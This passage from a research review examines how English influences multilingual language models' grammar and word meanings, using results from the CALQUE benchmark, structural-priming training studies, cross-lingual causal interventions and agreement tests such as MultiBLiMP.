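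Chinese writers use the passive far less than English writers do, and often list adjectives without "and". Llama's Chinese falls between the two languages. The researchers chose these sequences to illustrate the influence of English, so the counts don't show how much of the model's grammar English affects.

Training can reduce the accent. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to prefer Chinese answers written by people over versions that a model had translated into English and back. On question answering, the measured difference between the model's grammar and human grammar fell from 12.2 to between 9.4 and 9.8, and the model's score on a Chinese knowledge test did not drop. Other developers' training may already remove the most obvious signs of the accent. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' text resembles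 translated text, especially outside English, but that models are better at avoiding features readers notice, such as unnatural words.

Word meanings carry over too. The French word "cravate" means a necktie but, unlike the English "tie", can't mean something that fastens a saddle. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) asked 16 models for five meanings of each of 100 words in nine languages. The share of the models' answers that were missing from dictionaries of the language ranged from 20 per cent for Apertus 70B (2025) to 41 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B (2024), with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 (both 2025) at about 23 per cent. Roughly 70 per cent of the missing meanings appeared in English dictionaries. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the models had to supply five meanings even for words that have fewer.

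### I play of the cello

Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, ran the largest controlled test so far. Their dataset, CALQUE, takes its name from the linguists' term for an overly literal translation. It covers English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese, and three kinds of expression: things that happen to body parts ("I brushed my teeth"), everyday activities, and sensory experiences ("That tea tastes like cigarettes"). Each item has four sentences:

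| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Native wording | Je joue du violoncelle | I play the cello |
| Wording copied from the other language | Je joue le violoncelle | I play of the cello |

GPT-5.1 drafted many of the sentences, and native speakers corrected them. The researchers kept only pairs in which a native speaker preferred the native wording, whether strongly or weakly. Of the 5,583 pairs, 1,660 are in English and 2,671 are in the other six languages. The remaining 1,252 belong to a separate Japanese comparison.

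The two sentences in a pair can differ in length and in how common their words are. Nakai and colleagues therefore scored them with SLOR:

SLOR(S) = [log p(S) − log p_uni(S)] / |S|

Here p(S) is the probability the model gives the sentence, p_uni(S) is the product of the tokens' separate frequencies, and |S| is the number of tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that log p(S) is −20 and log p_uni(S) is −32 for "Je joue du violoncelle". For "Je joue le violoncelle", log p(S) is −21 and log p_uni(S) is −31, which is higher because "le" is more common than "du". If each sentence has four tokens, the scores are 3.0 and 2.5, so the native wording scores higher. The model fails on a pair when the copied wording scores higher, so guessing would give a failure rate of 50 per cent.

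The researchers tested 39 models and classed 28 of them as English-centric. The table gives failure rates for four of the English-centric models, followed by Swallow, which had extra training on Japanese, and Manacá, which was built for Brazilian Portuguese.

| Failures (%) | English | French | Chinese | German | Swedish | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B base (2026) | 5.1 | 18.7 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 43.0 | 45.9 | 57.4 |
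| Apertus 70B base (2025) | 7.5 | 16.1 | 45.0 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 49.9 | 61.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B base (2025) | 6.4 | 21.8 | 39.6 | 45.9 | 43.9 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| gpt-oss 120B (2025) | 8.8 | 19.9 | 45.3 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 45.3 | 65.7 |
| Swallow 13B (2023) | 6.2 | 28.9 | 54.4 | 66.2 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
| Manacá 1B base (2026) | 18.1 | 38.4 | 73.9 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 52.0 |

The models almost always reject "I play of the cello" and similar sentences, but they perform below chance in Portuguese. All 28 English-centric models gave a higher score to "Eu lavei meu rosto" ("I washed my face") than to "Eu lavei o rosto" ("I washed the face"), which Portuguese speakers prefer.

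The raw rates in the table exaggerate the contrast with English, because the English pairs are easier. Native speakers had a strong preference in 86 per cent of the English pairs, but in only 61 per cent of the pairs in other languages. For example, "I play of the cello" is wrong in English, while "Eu lavei meu rosto" is only less natural in Portuguese. The figure for French is 75 per cent, against 54 to 60 for the other five languages, which may help explain why French has the lowest failure rate of the six. When Nakai and colleagues looked only at pairs with a strong preference, the English-centric models still favoured native wording significantly more in English than in the other languages.

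The way the researchers chose their constructions also raises the failure rates. They started with corrections to sentences written by English-speaking language learners, and gave priority to patterns that one model, Tiny Aya (2026), often got wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a failure rate of 40 per cent on these constructions doesn't apply to German or Swedish in general.

Some failures can't be due to English. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B failed on 52.8 per cent of the English pairs, compared with 6.2 per cent for the base version. Instruction tuning has probably distorted the probabilities the model gives to sentences outside a conversation. Manacá's 52 per cent failure rate in Portuguese is also hard to attribute entirely to English, although the model is small and its training data may include plenty of English.

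Larger models did little better than smaller ones. From the smallest Gemma 4 base model to the largest, the failure rate stayed at 37.8 per cent in German, fell from 46.2 to 45.9 per cent in Japanese, and rose from 31.1 to 36.5 per cent in Chinese. Across four model families, the strength of native speakers' preference predicted the difference in scores better than model size did, although both effects were modest.

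English-centric models from different developers also tended to score low on the same pairs. The rank correlations between their scores ranged from about 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.36 to 0.64 between English-centric models and the rest. Nakai and colleagues suggest that shared features of their training explain this. That seems likely, but several of the non-English-centric models are small or date from 2023, and weaker models' scores would correlate less with the others' whatever language they were trained on.

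### Is it English, or is it just difficult?

A model with a poor grasp of Japanese might accept any oddly worded Japanese sentence, whatever its source. To test this, Nakai and colleagues wrote Japanese sentences that copy German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese wordings, and compared them with sentences of the same meaning that copy English. They used only cases where the native Japanese wording was strongly preferable to both. Models rejected the other languages' wordings more firmly than the English ones (p < 0.00000001), so a general weakness in Japanese can't be the whole explanation.

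The control has two gaps. The rating "strongly preferable" has no upper limit, so the Japanese sentences copied from French or German may be worse than those copied from English. Finer ratings would show whether they are. Sentence length may also matter. The natural Japanese for "I scratched my back" has no pronouns, while the English-like version adds both "I" and "my". SLOR is a per-token average, so a few easily predicted tokens can raise it. Mean log-probability gave similar results, but it is also a per-token average.

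Even a perfect control of this kind wouldn't show why a model uses English-like wording. As with Spanish, the model could pick it up from translated text instead of carrying it over from English, and Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two explanations.

### What languages share inside a model

Researchers can narrow down the cause by controlling a model's training data or by altering its internal states while it processes a sentence.

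Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, controlled the training. They trained 16 small models on English paired with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek, varying which language came first and whether the first one continued once the second began. They then tested structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure. In bilingual people it works across languages, so a Dutch sentence built like "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" makes them more likely to use the "to" structure in English. For models, the measure is the relative probability of the "to" version after a given first sentence, or prime:

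P("to" version | prime) / [P("to" version | prime) + P("the boxer a hat" version | prime)]

If this value is higher after a matching Dutch sentence than after a non-matching one, the model must represent something about the structure that both languages share. In the English–Dutch model, priming was absent until Dutch training began and became stable within 600 steps, or about 4.9 million tokens of Dutch. Priming was more robust for Dutch and Spanish than for Polish and Greek, which are less similar to English. *Beetle* (2026) repeated one of the Dutch–English tests on new bilingual models and found priming in nearly all of them, even after small amounts of second-language text.

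Other languages primed English more strongly than English primed them, whichever language the model had learned first. This is surprising, because if shared structure were enough to make English dominate, English would more likely have the stronger effect. Arnett and colleagues suggest that word order matters more in English than in languages like Polish, where word endings show much of a sentence's structure. They also warn that stray English in the other languages' training text could have strengthened the effect. English made up at most three quarters of any model's training text. Guo and colleagues report that only 8 per cent of Llama 3.1's training text was in other languages, so the results may not hold for models trained so heavily on English.

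Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, altered the internal states directly. Take "The man near the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The men near the cabinet", which calls for "are". Let b be a hidden state from the first phrase and s the matching state from the second. The researchers trained a single direction a (a list of numbers with length 1) and changed the first state to:

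b + (s·a − b·a) a

This replaces only the part of *b* that lies along *a*. If *a* encodes whether a word is singular or plural, the model should then favour "are". The important step was to learn a direction in one language and use it in another, for instance to turn a singular verb into a plural one in Italian.

Borrowing a direction from one language to use in another worked across 15 languages, for verb agreement, pronoun gender, and questions like "I know what she saw", where the object has moved to the front. The models were mGPT (2022), Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (2024) and Tiny Aya. Borrowed directions changed the output much more than control directions, such as one learned for a different construction, and worked better between languages with similar grammar. In mGPT, the languages that shared most with others tended to be those most typical of the group. The amount of training text predicted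 sharing less consistently. Both findings are only suggestive, because they come from at most 13 languages.

If English patterns spread mainly through this kind of sharing, they should affect Swedish more than Japanese, but CALQUE found similar failure rates in the two languages. The comparison is rough, though, because Boguraev and colleagues studied constructions that the languages have in common, while CALQUE consists of cases where they differ.

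Translation forces a model to deal with such differences. French puts most adjectives after the noun ("voiture verte", "car green"), while Dutch puts them before it. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one prompt into another. In one example, Llama 3 8B (2024) was translating "I saw the green car" into French, and the researchers inserted states from a prompt about translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch. The most likely next word depended on the layer they replaced:

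| Layers replaced | Most likely next word | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | voiture (French, "car") | nothing |
| From layer 14 | verte (French, "green") | word order |
| From layer 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| From layer 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and content |

The model thus selected a word order before a language. The same was true in eight of nine combinations of model and construction, using mGPT, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse 8B (2024). However, the effect on word order alone was small. Averaged over languages, it peaked at a 5 to 10 percentage point rise in probability for Llama and Aya, and at most 2 points for mGPT.

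The researchers also checked which words Llama's middle layers favoured. When the model was translating into French, these were often English words in French order, with "apple" ahead of "red". The model seems to draw on English for concepts here, but not for grammar. This weakens one argument from the attachment studies. Lee and colleagues suspected that models translate Korean into English internally and then attach relative clauses the English way, but a model could pass through English words and still keep the other language's structure.

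However, the adjective test involves a rule that the model can hardly miss. Portuguese speakers' preference for "the face" over "my face" is a habit rather than a rule, and a model may put words in the right order but still choose the wrong ones.

### When shared grammar helps

Where two languages follow the same principle, what a model learns from one should help it with the other, and models do much better on tests of strict grammatical rules than on CALQUE. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested 42 models on more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. All the pairs concern agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, as in "The boys walk" against "The boys walks". Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B (2024 and 2025, base versions) both averaged 90.2 per cent. Size clearly helped, as Llama 3 70B did significantly better than the 8B version in 48 languages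 and significantly worse in none.

Model size helps with agreement but not with CALQUE, possibly because published text almost always obeys agreement rules but does contain English-like wordings, especially in translations. A larger model can therefore predict such text better without avoiding those wordings. A model could also pass every agreement test and still write Chinese with too many passives.

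Agreement is also one of the easier things for models to get right. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" and notes that small Goldfish models average 95.8 per cent on it across European languages. Words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negative, can be much harder. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), six models averaged 86.4 per cent on Icelandic agreement but 66.7 per cent on such words, although the lower figure is based on only 47 pairs.

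The Goldfish models (2024) also show that training on other languages may help little. Each learned a single language from at most one gigabyte of text. They still did significantly better than Llama 3 8B in 39 of 70 languages and significantly worse in only seven, so Llama's extensive knowledge of English didn't make up for its weaknesses in those 39. Jumelet and colleagues can't say whether Llama had too little text in those languages, worse text, or too many languages to fit into one model.

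A model can also fail in another language for reasons unrelated to English. In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) wrote tests for three languages whose grammar differs sharply from that of English, and had native speakers check a sample of the test pairs. They tested 18 versions of mGPT, BLOOM, XGLM, XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual BERT, all first released between 2018 and 2022.

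| Language | What the model must get right | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | The verb form that goes with the subject marker "ne" | 87.3 |
| Basque | An auxiliary that agrees with the subject, the object and the indirect object | 74.1 |
| Swahili | A prefix that matches the subject's noun class | 50.4 |

In Basque, the models' errors clustered in sentences with an indirect object, which need a separate set of auxiliaries. Indirect objects were about eight times rarer than subjects in a sample of annotated Basque text, so the models had probably seen too few examples to learn these forms. In Swahili, the models scored close to chance. In a sentence meaning "The houses of these old scientists are red", "red" must take the prefix that agrees with "houses", even though "scientists" is nearer. Accuracy was highest when only a short phrase separated the subject from its verb. Neither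 pattern seems to come from English, which has no noun classes and no agreement with objects.

In Hindi, multilingual BERT preferred the habitual verb form ("eats") even after "ne", which requires the completed form ("ate"). The completed form is slightly more common in annotated Hindi text, so frequency in Hindi doesn't explain the error. Kryvosheieva and Levy do not identify the cause.

People also carry patterns between languages, which linguists call positive transfer when it helps and negative transfer when it causes a mistake. Fernández's bilinguals, for example, attached relative clauses in their second language the way they did in their dominant one. A model that carries English patterns into Portuguese is therefore unlike a native speaker, but it may closely resemble an English speaker who learned Portuguese later. Nobody has yet given CALQUE's pairs to such learners. If advanced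 learners chose "Eu lavei meu rosto" about as often as the models do, and had trouble with the same sentences, that would be evidence that the models resemble second-language speakers.
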